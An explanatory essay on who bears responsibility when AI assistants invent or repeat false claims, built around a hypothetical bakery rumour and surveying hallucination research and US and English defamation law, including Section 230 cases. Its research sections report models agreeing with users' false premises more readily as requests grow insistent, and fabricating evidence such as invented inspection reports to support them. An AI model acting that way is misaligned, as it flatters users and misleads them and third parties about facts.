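# Repeating versus inventing falsehoods: who is responsible when an AI spreads a false claim

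## Inventing, repeating and endorsing a false claim

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes make false claims. They invent some of these claims and repeat others that a blogger, a newspaper, a propaganda site or another machine made first. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much this difference should matter. Is a company as responsible when its AI repeats a falsehood, or lends it credibility, as when its AI invents one?

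In a hypothetical case, a blogger writes that health inspectors have closed a local bakery because of rats. In fact, the bakery has no rats and is open every day. About 200 people read the post. Some weeks later, a customer asks an AI assistant about the bakery, and the assistant could give any one of the following answers.

- "The bakery closed in March after a kitchen fire." There was no fire, and no source anywhere reports one.
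- "Health inspectors closed the bakery because of rats."
- "According to a local blog, health inspectors closed the bakery because of rats."
- "A local blogger wrote that inspectors closed the bakery because of rats, but the inspectors' register lists no closure and the bakery is open."
- "Two other shops nearby sell fresh bread." The customer had asked where to buy bread now that rats had closed the bakery.

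With the kitchen fire, the assistant invents, or originates, a false claim. The flat sentence about rats repeats someone else's claim and also endorses it, because it presents the rats as fact in the assistant's own voice. Naming the blog adds attribution, which tells the reader whose claim it is. An attributed claim can still be endorsed, since writers often use "according to" for things they believe, and a hurried reader may remember the rats and forget the blog. The answer that cites the register repeats the blogger's claim and rejects it. The advice about other shops may be entirely true, but it leaves the customer as sure of the rats as before. All the answers that stem from the rat story can also amplify it, which means bringing it to more people or making them believe it more firmly. Even the rebuttal may reach someone who had never heard of the blog.

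Computer scientists tend to call most of this hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, which covers both the rats and the kitchen fire. The survey's finer distinction between factuality and faithfulness errors is more useful here. A factuality error is a mismatch with the world, and a faithfulness error is a mismatch with the instructions or text given to the model. If an assistant reads the blog post and states as fact that inspectors closed the bakery, its answer is faithful to the post but factually wrong. If the provider (the company that offers the AI to the public) tests only for faithfulness, it won't catch this error.

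### How a language model comes to write something false

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and writes by producing likely continuations. It produces true sentences only to the extent that they are likely. It can produce a false claim in several ways, which differ in whether anyone had made the claim before.

If many people write that something is so, a model trained on their writing will tend to imitate them and write it too. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early set of test questions built around popular misconceptions, calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" when the training text made it likely. It predicted that larger models would give more of these answers because they match their training text better. Providers have since worked to counter this tendency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,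 2025) reports that later stages of training, which use ratings of a model's answers, make models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Imitation is a diffuse kind of repetition. Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that providers disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to trace an answer back to a document. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a false continuation can become more likely than the true one simply because the true fact is rare in the training text or appears there in inconsistent forms. A claim's likelihood therefore doesn't prove that anyone made it. The bakery post, with its 200 readers, would probably leave little trace in a model through training.

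The claim about the rats is much more likely to reach an answer through retrieval. Software searches the web for the user's question and gives the pages it finds to the model, which uses them to write its answer. If the blog post is among those pages, the model may repeat its claim. This is repetition in the ordinary sense, with a source that anyone can open and read. It is not rare. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims circulating online, in some cases after it had already written about them.

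However, the source of a false claim may not have lied. Shao recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The story's author was joking and asserted nothing, so the assertion came from Google's system, even though the words came from the story.

Users also supply falsehoods. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a scoring rule that fails a response if it treats a false assumption in the question as true. The advice about other bread shops fails under that rule, even though it never mentions rats. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) built questions from roughly 13,000 claims, worded at five levels of insistence from a neutral enquiry to a demand for an article with citations. The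 models agreed with false claims more often as the wording grew more insistent.

So far the model has only repeated the user's own claim back to the user, but sometimes it also invents evidence for the claim. When Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures of two models by hand, around 12% involved fabricated evidence, almost always where the user had demanded a piece of writing in support of the claim. A customer who asks for a letter to the council citing the inspection report on the rats may well get a letter that cites an invented report, with a date and reference number. This is a mixed case, because the model repeats the customer's claim about the rats but makes up the report.

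Models can also make up answers to questions about things that do not exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model, designed to run on the user's own device, that did this for more than two thirds of 110 such false-premise questions. Comparable small models did so far less often, which suggests that the behavior depends a good deal on how a provider builds and trains a model and is not inherent to the technology.

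An answer can also mix invention and repetition by joining true facts about different parties. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) showed that models can write biographies full of true claims that add up to a false one, because the claims belong to different people with the same name. The study used 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 entries on average. Suppose inspectors did close a bakery for rats, but in another town, under the same name. The assistant could then write the blogger's exact sentence without drawing on the blog. Strictly speaking, this is an invention, since no source made the claim about the local bakery. But a checker who looked up "bakery", "rats" and "closed" would find an honest source for all three.

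Filling a gap is invention proper. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts by assuming training text with no errors in it, so that no false answer can be a copy of anything. It then compares writing with the task of judging. Take a set of sentences, half of them valid and half random errors, and treat the model as calling a sentence valid whenever it gives that sentence a probability above a fixed threshold. The share of errors in what the model writes is then at least

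2 × (share misjudged) − (number of valid sentences ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which ordinary training keeps small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the middle term is tiny, and no pattern helps a model to judge a date that it has not seen. A related result is easier to picture: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

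Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in twenty chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Whether and why a small bakery shut last March is the same kind of fact as a person's birthday.

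A model can also invent an answer when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that persist however the question is worded from errors that a model makes even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly. For example, an assistant may correctly say that a bakery is open, then blame a fire when someone asks why it closed. The distinction matters for responsibility because ignorance is a better excuse than carelessness, insofar as either word applies to a machine.

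### Who might have to answer

A blogger made the claim in the rat story, and a reader who wants to hold someone responsible will look to the blogger first, unless the blogger is anonymous, was joking, or is a machine. The simplest reason to think the cases differ is that the kitchen fire story has no such author, and responsibility for an invention can only fall on the parties around the assistant.

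The provider chose the training text, the retrieval software and the tests. A second company may offer the provider's model to the public, as when a delivery service puts it on its own website under its own name. Air Canada was in this position when its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and it faced legal consequences. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) places some responsibility on users who frame a task deceptively or present unverified output as authoritative, and some on a model's design when the model fabricates references to suit the user. On this account, sharing responsibility does not weaken it, and the shares are not equal.

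That leaves the system itself, which some people do blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed participants chatbot behaviour that manipulates users. In a scenario about opaque reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. The sample is small and the scenario did not involve a false claim about a third party, so the figures are weak evidence of how the public would judge the bakery case.

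Most philosophers don't hold the machine itself responsible. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) accepts that people can judge a model's output by moral standards but denies that the model can properly be held morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that this is the majority view of current computers, though some dissent. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, for instance, compare artificial agents to dogs, which people can correct without thinking them morally responsible. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds a practical worry, that blaming the model lets the people and institutions behind it escape notice.

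### Liability, blame and the duty to repair

The word "responsible" has at least three meanings here, and they are easily confused. One is legal liability, which means that a court can order someone to pay or to stop. Liability depends on local law and does not always require fault. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) gives the example of owners who are strictly liable for damage that their livestock cause.

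Moral blame requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require a causal connection to the outcome, an ability to know what might follow, and freedom to act otherwise. A blogger who made up the claim about rats meets all three conditions. The provider's case is harder because its system caused the customer's false belief, but nobody at the company had heard of the bakery. Goetze concludes from such gaps in control and foresight that often no human is clearly to blame for what an autonomous system does.

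Goetze's main example is a military drone that kills a child in circumstances its designers could not predict. That reasoning applies only partly to chatbots. No engineer could foresee the kitchen fire, but Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, have published an explanation of why models produce exactly this type of falsehood. So the disagreement is about whether foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame when nobody could foresee the particular case.

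People can have a duty to repair harm they are not to blame for. Goetze imagines a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did nothing wrong, yet they owe an apology and help with the mess, and something would be amiss if they merely scolded the child as a stranger might. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement, because the parents' agency is mixed up with the child's conduct and has no exact boundary. Goetze argues that developers stand in a similar relation to their systems, and so owe the people harmed an apology, compensation where possible, an explanation and a fix. One weakness is that the strength of the duty depends on how central the relation is to a person's identity, which is easier to judge for a parent or an engineer than for a corporation.

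The repair needed also depends on how the assistant came to make the false claim. If it invented the fire, the provider can stop the falsehood at its source by correcting its own system. If it repeated the blogger's claim about rats, the post stays online after that correction, and the blogger still owes the bakery a retraction.

### Five positions and four questions

One position, from defamation law, is that whoever repeats a falsehood is as responsible for it as if they had published it first. Some instead treat the AI as a carrier of other people's words, like a bookshop, whose owner is responsible for a specific false statement only after someone has pointed it out. Others reply that an AI that rewrites its sources in new sentences does more than carry them, so its provider is as responsible for the result as for its own words. A fourth view ties responsibility to the added harm, meaning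 the damage the bakery would have avoided if the assistant had not repeated the blog post's claim. Finally, some blame the blogger for making the claim, or the customer for believing it without checking.

Four questions are in dispute. Does an assistant endorse a claim when it reports the claim and names the source? Can anyone tell afterwards whether the AI repeated a falsehood or invented it? When an AI repeats a claim, how many more people does the claim reach, and how much more firmly do they believe it? What did the provider know about the falsehood, and what could it have corrected?

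## The view that whoever repeats a falsehood answers for it

The idea that a repeater is as responsible as an inventor comes from defamation, the branch of law that lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under its section 558, which Yale Law Tech (2021) reprints in a handout, a claimant has to show four things:

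- a false and defamatory statement about the claimant;
- publication of that statement to a third party, without a privilege (a legally recognised reason for making it);
- fault on the publisher's part, amounting at least to negligence;
- either special harm, which usually means a financial loss, or a type of statement for which the law requires no proof of such harm.

A statement is defamatory if it tends to lower someone in the community's estimation or discourage others from dealing with them. Telling one other person is enough to publish it. The assistant's answer about the bakery is published if a customer asks for it, but not if the owner asks and keeps it private. Some people have argued that a chatbot's answers aren't published because each goes to a single user. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, replies in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that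 defamation law has always applied to personal letters.

These elements limit which falsehoods the defamation rule covers. When Google's AI Overview cited the April Fool's story about bees powering computers, it harmed nobody's reputation, so nobody could sue for defamation. Anyone who wants to hold repeaters responsible for such falsehoods can use the reasoning behind the rule but can't apply the rule itself.

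### Why "the blog says" is no defence

Under section 578 of the Restatement, a person who repeats defamatory matter is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it". This republication rule has an exception for those who merely deliver the material, such as bookshops.

English lawyers call their version the repetition rule. Lord Justice Ward explained it in the Court of Appeal case *Roberts v Gable* (2007). If A makes a defamatory claim about B and C repeats it, C can defend it as true only by proving that the claim itself is true, not just that A made it. This applies even if C believed A and named A as the source.

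So attributing the claim to "a local blog" does not protect the assistant's provider. The blogger did write about rats, but a court would ask whether the bakery had any. Expressing doubt doesn't necessarily help either. *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, cites Martin v. Wilson, a 1985 Rhode Island case about a newspaper that reported a rumour linking a local developer to arson. The newspaper added that some residents were stretching the facts and that fire officials suspected local kids. The court held that the report could still be defamatory.

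Judges did not always take this view. Lord Kenyon, an English judge of the late eighteenth century, thought that people who accurately named the source of a slander had a good defence, partly because the victim could then sue the source. James Kent rejected that argument for printed libels in *Dole v. Lyon*, an 1813 New York Supreme Court case. Kent pointed out that the public may not know how worthless the original author is, and may believe the story because someone with a good reputation has passed it on. Without the printer, he added, the calumny "would fall harmless to the ground". He also noted that the original author may be a vagrant whom the courts can't find, or may have no money to pay damages.

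English judges reached a similar view of spoken repetition in *M'Pherson v Daniels* (1829). One of them added that the injury may vary greatly with the speaker's standing and the size of the audience. A repeater can therefore do more damage than the author. The judges in a later New Zealand newspaper case went further and thought the original slander would have done almost no damage if the paper had not published it.

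Press Gazette, a trade magazine for journalists, explains that English judges wanted to stop juries from finding a report of a rumour true just because the rumour existed, or from giving the report a milder meaning than the original allegation. Otherwise a newspaper could print any libel by finding someone else to say it first.

Most of this applies to the bakery. The blogger had 200 readers, may be anonymous, and probably couldn't pay much. A customer who reads the assistant's answer doesn't see the blog's spelling mistakes or the blogger's long-running feud with the baker, and so has less reason to doubt the claim than a reader of the original post. The laundering worry applies too, because someone who wants to spread a libel could post it on an obscure page and wait for assistants to repeat it.

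In the United States, however, a federal statute called Section 230 exempts online services and their users from the republication rule for much of what they pass on from others. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers AI answers.

### When the law allows repetition

Courts make exceptions where the public has reason to know that somebody made an allegation, whether or not it is true. The oldest relevant exception is the fair report privilege, which covers accurate and even-handed accounts of trials, public meetings of government bodies and official reports. In many American states it applies even when the reporter knows that a witness is probably lying, because people cannot judge their courts and councils without knowing what was said there.

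An AI assistant would have a good claim to the privilege if the health inspectors themselves had wrongly published a closure notice for the bakery and the assistant had summarised it accurately. But a blog post is not an official proceeding, and accuracy is a hard condition for software that paraphrases to meet. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* describes claims by a plaintiff named Grybniak over answers from Google's AI and from Grok, xAI's assistant. The answers concerned a securities case under provisions that do not establish fraudulent intent. Grok allegedly cited both the SEC, the US securities regulator, and a federal court ruling. The SEC reference seems to have been correct and the court reference wrong. A provider could lose the privilege through an error of that size, even in an answer that otherwise names its sources properly.

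Neutral reportage extends the same idea beyond government. It goes back to *Edwards v. National Audubon Society, Inc.* (1977), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In 1972 the New York Times reported that the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, had accused defenders of the insecticide DDT of lying for pay about bird numbers. The reporter had got the names of five scientists from the society, tried to reach them all, and printed the denials of those who answered. Three of the five sued, and a jury awarded them about $20,000 each.

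The appeals court threw out the verdict. It held that when a responsible, prominent organisation makes serious charges against a public figure, the press may report them accurately and disinterestedly, whatever the reporter privately thinks of them, because it is news that such an organisation made them. A publisher who endorses the charges, or distorts them to attack someone, loses the protection.

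Few defendants can rely on this privilege. According to Volokh, most courts that have considered it have rejected it, including New York's highest court. The Digital Media Law Project adds that even some states that recognise it may not extend it to non-traditional publishers. The defence would fail in the bakery case anyway, because a local blogger is not a prominent organisation and a small bakery is not a public figure. An assistant that summarised a row between a large charity and a government minister, and included both sides' statements, would have a better argument. It wouldn't matter that the assistant has no private views to set aside.

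The English version, called reportage, has somewhat different conditions, and *Roberts v Gable* shows how lenient they can be. In 2003 *Searchlight*, an anti-fascist magazine, reported that two factions of the far-right British National Party were accusing each other of stealing the collection from a rally. The article repeated an allegation that two brothers had threatened to "kneecap, torture and kill" their rivals. Its writer, Gerry Gable, believed the allegations, had not asked the brothers for comment, and suggested sarcastically that the police might now be more interested in them. The judges still found for the magazine, because the quarrel was a matter of public interest and the article as a whole reported that the accusations existed without presenting them as true. Gable therefore had no duty to verify them.

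The Court of Appeal also said that the test is objective, so a writer's declared intention does not settle whether a report is neutral. A judge could apply the test to an assistant's answer without working out what, if anything, the assistant intended. The court added that a reporter loses protection by adopting the allegation. The Daily Telegraph lost such a case against the politician George Galloway because it went beyond the documents its reporter found in Baghdad and used their contents to make its own accusation. An assistant does something similar when it reads "a blogger alleges" and writes "inspectors found".

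Even a strictly neutral answer about the rats would have trouble qualifying as reportage, which protects people who report a dispute. The customer only wanted to know whether the bakery was open and whether it had rats. I suspect that most questions to assistants are like this, and that the privileges for newsworthy allegations will cover only a small share of their answers.

The wire-service defence is the exception that fits best. In 1933 a Florida court excused a newspaper for reprinting a story from a news agency with a reputation for reliability, and many other American courts have followed. A local paper can't reinvestigate every dispatch and can reasonably trust a good agency. An assistant that retrieves an agency's report and repeats it faithfully is in much the same position, but one that repeats a blog with 200 readers is not. The defence is also hard to use when the model learned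 the claim in training, because the provider may be unable to show which source the claim came from.

American law also has a privilege for private warnings. It protects someone who tells a friend about a rumour that the friend's employee is a thief, as long as the speaker calls it a rumour. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh ties this to the special duty that friends and relatives owe each other, and thinks that passing the same rumour to a stranger may be actionable. The privilege may therefore not cover AI assistants, since they answer strangers.

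### The bakery answers under the rule

The republication rule doesn't apply to the invented kitchen fire, since the provider would be the original publisher of that claim. The bakery might still lose a defamation suit over it, because customers don't usually think less of a baker whose oven caught fire. The claim would keep them away, but it may not be defamatory. The provider could then have no liability for defamation over the falsehood its AI invented, whereas the one it repeated, about rats, plainly damages the bakery's reputation.

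The rule gives the same result for the flat statement about the rats and the version that names the blog. Both count as publishing the allegation and neither fits an exception, so the bakery would move on to the question of fault.

The answer that quotes the blogger and then cites the inspectors' register is a harder case. Volokh notes that a comment in the Restatement makes a republisher liable even if he expressly says he does not believe the statement. In an article about a case brought by the Blair family's former nanny, the law firm Swan Turton quotes an English judge, Lord Justice Simon Brown, who found it very difficult to imagine a mere printed denial neutralising a libel.

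But the assistant went beyond a denial and gave the customer evidence that the blogger was wrong, and courts consider everything a reader sees. The barristers' chambers 5RB (2016) reports a case in which the claimant wanted the judge to treat reported allegations as the publisher's own assertion of guilt before weighing the denials. The judge called that approach artificial. Read as a whole, the assistant's answer clears the bakery, and I think a court would probably say so. Any rule that covered this answer would also cover Full Fact and every other fact-checker that quotes a claim to refute it.

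The advice about other bread shops contains no statement about the bakery. A court can consider implied assertions, but it could find one here only through a strained reading, so the rule doesn't apply to this answer.

On this view, a customer who copies the claim about the rats into an online review can also be responsible for it, because the customer has repeated it too. An article published by the Dallas Bar Association (2026) suggests that suits against people who republish an AI's output fit traditional defamation law more naturally than suits against AI companies do.

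### Can the rule apply to a machine that answers millions?

Several scholars think that ordinary defamation law can deal with AI companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that defamation has never required the defendant to have written the words, only to have published them culpably. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company was held liable for misprinting a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in the phone book. On this account, it makes no difference whether a false statement came from a person, a wire service or a program.

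An obvious objection is that the rule grew up around people who chose what to repeat. In *Dole v. Lyon*, the printer received a note with the libel disclosing that another newspaper had refused to print it, and Kent remarked that this printer deserved no sympathy as an inadvertent or ignorant publisher. Nobody at an AI company reads, or could read, each answer before the customer does. Language models generate billions of statements a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025). Volokh concedes, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, that allowing libel suits over AI output will bring many more of them, with or without merit.

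Lidsky and Daves take the objection furthest in *Inevitable Errors*. They want defamation law to leave "breathing space" for hallucinations, as it does for some human mistakes. Courts would treat companies as distributors if they warned users and kept search records for a time. Lidsky and Daves are writing about invented falsehoods, but if a company deserves latitude for what its model makes up, it presumably deserves at least as much for what the model repeats.

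Defenders of the rule can reply that the objection confuses two elements of defamation, publication and fault. The republication rule settles only that the provider published the claim, while the impossibility of checking every answer bears on whether it was at fault. Dickinson sees two ways for a provider to be at fault. Either the falsehood came from a defective design when a better one was available, or the provider learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it despite having a chance to correct it. Public figures must prove more, but a bakery is an ordinary private claimant. Such claimants may be able to win by showing negligence in how the company designed or ran its program, according to a review of Volokh's work on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes would not defeat the claim because, as Volokh points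 out, users can perhaps sign away their own rights, but not the bakery's.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it makes the rule weaker than it first appears. If fault decides most cases, a provider can be treated "as if" it had published first and still win because it was not at fault. The inquiry into fault would also differ for inventions and repetitions, since a company could be careful about one and careless about the other. With the kitchen fire, a court would ask whether the company should have built the model to indicate when it had no information. With the rats, it would ask whether the software should have relied on a blogger's claim about a health inspection when it could easily have checked the inspectors' register.

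The reply is also weaker in England, where fault has played a smaller part. In the House of Lords' *Jones v Hulton (E.) & Company* (1909), a newspaper had published defamatory statements about a man with an unusual name, whom the author and editor believed to be fictitious. A real man with that name sued, and the judges held that the paper could not defend itself by showing that it hadn't meant to defame him. An English court following that approach would not excuse a provider merely because nobody at the company had heard of the bakery. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) suggests that other defences, such as honest opinion and qualified privilege, might help AI companies, but a statement that inspectors found rats is hard to defend as an opinion.

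## The view that a carrier of others' words answers only after notice

The republication rule has long spared people who deliver words without editing them. The law treats a bookshop that sells a libellous biography as a distributor, not a publisher, and some lawyers, including Lidsky and Daves, want courts to treat AI companies similarly. On this view, the bakery could recover from the assistant's provider over the claim about rats only if the provider knew, or had reason to know, about the claim and let the assistant go on making it.

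A carrier handles far more words than it can check. If it were liable for all of them, it would carry only what it had checked, and readers would lose the rest. The victim can still sue the author, and can also sue the carrier once someone has alerted it to the falsehood. This reasoning plainly applies to a bookshop. Courts have argued for 35 years about how much of it applies to online services, and an AI company that wants a carrier's protection has to rely on those cases.

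### The bookshop rule

The American rule, in section 581 of the Restatement, is that a person who only delivers or transmits someone else's defamatory words is liable only if that person knows, or has reason to know, that they are defamatory. A complaint is the usual way to find out, but not the only one. According to the Restatement's commentary, a bookshop need not examine the books of a reputable publisher, but it takes a risk if it stocks an author known for scandalous books. The provider of an AI assistant that drew on a site notorious for made-up scandals might take the same risk, even if no one had complained.

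The same section treats radio and television stations as original publishers, even of other people's words, because they choose their programmes and take an active part in broadcasting them. Passing on many words is therefore not enough to make someone a mere carrier.

The argument that society needs carriers appears in *Smith v. California* (1959), a US Supreme Court case about obscenity. A Los Angeles ordinance made it an offence for booksellers to keep an obscene book in their shops, even if they did not know its contents. The Court struck the ordinance down, reasoning that booksellers who faced punishment for books they had not read would stock only books they had read, so the public would lose lawful books along with unlawful ones.

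English law has a similar defence in section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996. It protects someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a libel. The defence softens the strict approach of *Jones v Hulton*, but to rely on it, an AI company would have to explain why a system that composes a sentence has no part in writing or editing it.

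### From CompuServe to Section 230

CompuServe, an early online service, sold its subscribers access to forums and databases. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe over what Rumorville had published about them. CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before its subscribers could. A federal judge in New York found that it had no more editorial control over the newsletter than a library or newsstand would have. The libel claim failed because the claimants had not shown that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the statements.

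Prodigy, a competitor, presented itself as a family service. It published content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive words, and had forum leaders who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud over a share offering. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that Prodigy's efforts to control content made it a publisher. (The firm's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

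After these two rulings, a service that ignored what its users wrote faced less legal risk than one that tried to moderate it. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. One of its provisions bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Another protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

Section 230 does not mention distributors, so it was unclear whether a service could still be liable after a complaint. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to ring Kenneth Zeran, who was not involved. Zeran received death threats and at one point an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement,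 but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was liable as a distributor because it had notice. The court held that distributors are a kind of publisher in defamation law, and that Section 230 therefore protected AOL even after notice.

The judges feared that liability after notice would let anyone who disliked a statement get it removed easily. A service would have to investigate every complaint quickly, and since it could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting one, it would usually delete. The same could happen with an AI assistant. A baker who really did have rats could complain to the provider, and if the provider couldn't easily find out the truth, it would probably stop its assistant from mentioning rats and that bakery together.

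Zeran's case also shows that the author's liability may be of little use. Zeran never sued the person who posted the advertisements, and maintained that AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify that person. James Kent had already worried in 1813 about authors whom the courts could not find.

American courts have mostly followed *Zeran*, so US law protects platforms more than the bookshop argument requires. Congress has chosen notice rules for some other harms. Since 1998, a service that hosts pirated material has generally had to remove it after a proper notice or risk liability for the infringement. A 2025 statute requires platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither rule would help a bakery harmed by a false claim.

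### A service that helps to write

Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that it asks whether the defendant is an online service, whether the claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and whether another party provided the information. A service fails the last test if it helped to create or develop the information, even in part.

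The leading case on that limit is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had rooms with people who wanted them. To sign up, users had to use menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and what they would accept in a housemate. Two fair-housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the questions, or the searches that filtered listings by the answers, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly illegal content. Section 230 did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in an open box for additional comments, where the site gave them no specific guidance.

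The test is whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, which correcting a user's spelling does not do. In the Ninth Circuit's 2024 *Calise* case, Facebook users alleged that Meta had sought out disreputable advertisers and helped them target vulnerable people. The court ruled that a duty to vet the advertisements would have been a publisher's duty, and that seeking out and selecting advertisers did not add to the advertisements' illegality.

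Generative AI makes this kind of help much more substantial. *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), in a federal district court in California, concerned a share fraud that began with advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, the television investor Kevin O'Leary appeared to promote a private investment group. Meta had offered AI enhancements to advertisers, and the court found fairly easily that this could count as taking part in what made the advertisements illegal, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). If a company can lose its protection by touching up a fraudster's advertisement, a company whose assistant composes the whole sentence about the rats has a weaker claim to that protection.

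### Whether recommending is still carrying

Social media companies do not rewrite posts, but they use software to select who sees them. A bookshop similarly makes some books more visible by putting them in the window, but every passer-by sees the same display.

The Supreme Court considered recommendation software in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a suit by relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. They argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Court unanimously disagreed. It saw the algorithms as infrastructure that matched content with users likely to want it, whatever the content was. This resembles the idea of a neutral carrier, but the Court decided the case under the law on aiding terrorism, not Section 230. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided the same day, it declined to say whether Section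 230 covers recommendations.

A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court described platforms' decisions about how to select and order posts as expressive choices that the First Amendment can protect. Companies had wanted that result because it limits what states can force them to display. But it also let claimants argue that if a recommendation is the platform's own expression, it is not information provided by someone else.

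The Third Circuit accepted the argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves. She tried it and died. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's claims about the algorithm, because its recommendations were TikTok's own speech. It added that the result might have differed if the girl had found the videos by searching for them. That remark helps AI assistants a little, since the customer asked about the bakery, much as a user searches for a video.

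Other courts have ruled the opposite way. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social Media Algorithmic Content Recommendation* (2025) describes a New York appeals court's ruling on the 2022 racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. Survivors and victims' relatives alleged that social media had radicalised the gunman. The court held that sorting and displaying other people's posts is publishing, and warned that a contrary ruling would bring "the end of the Internet as we know it".

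The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in April 2026 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. Two Rohingya women, members of a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion. They alleged that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts because they attracted more reactions, and that this encouraged users to write more of them. The judges ruled that matching users with posts is a publisher's work, and that the algorithm had not contributed to what made the posts unlawful. They also dismissed the argument that Meta was only a distributor, calling this "a distinction without a difference" after years of broad rulings.

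All three judges on the panel nevertheless thought that their court's earlier rulings, which bound them, had gone too far. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, argued that a recommendation carries its own message, which belongs to the company that makes it. Judge Nelson would give "publisher" its traditional meaning, which would restore the old line between publishers and distributors and make notice matter again. Nelson also pointed out that a recommendation can be speech under the First Amendment without being the platform's own content under Section 230, and that neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court has worked out how the two fit together. The claimants asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

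The Ninth Circuit had not changed course by November 2026. In *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a victim of sex trafficking argued that Instagram's software had encouraged connections between traffickers and vulnerable users. The court held that Section 230 barred that claim, but not the claim that Meta had failed to provide an adequate way to report trafficking, since better reporting tools would not necessarily force Meta to monitor posts. The ruling sets no precedent, and the lower court still has to decide whether the reporting claim is valid in other respects. But it suggests that a company that wants to answer only after notice should at least give people a way to notify it, a modest duty that fits the bookshop rule well.

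Later that month, New York's highest court dismissed the Buffalo claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit by four votes to three, holding that the gunman's decision to kill was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain from the platforms' design. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, notes that the court relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the claimants had not specified what was addictive about those services. The court therefore left open the main question, whether recommending counts as carrying. Lawyers at the firm Crowell think the conflict between the federal appeals courts may push the Supreme Court to take it up.

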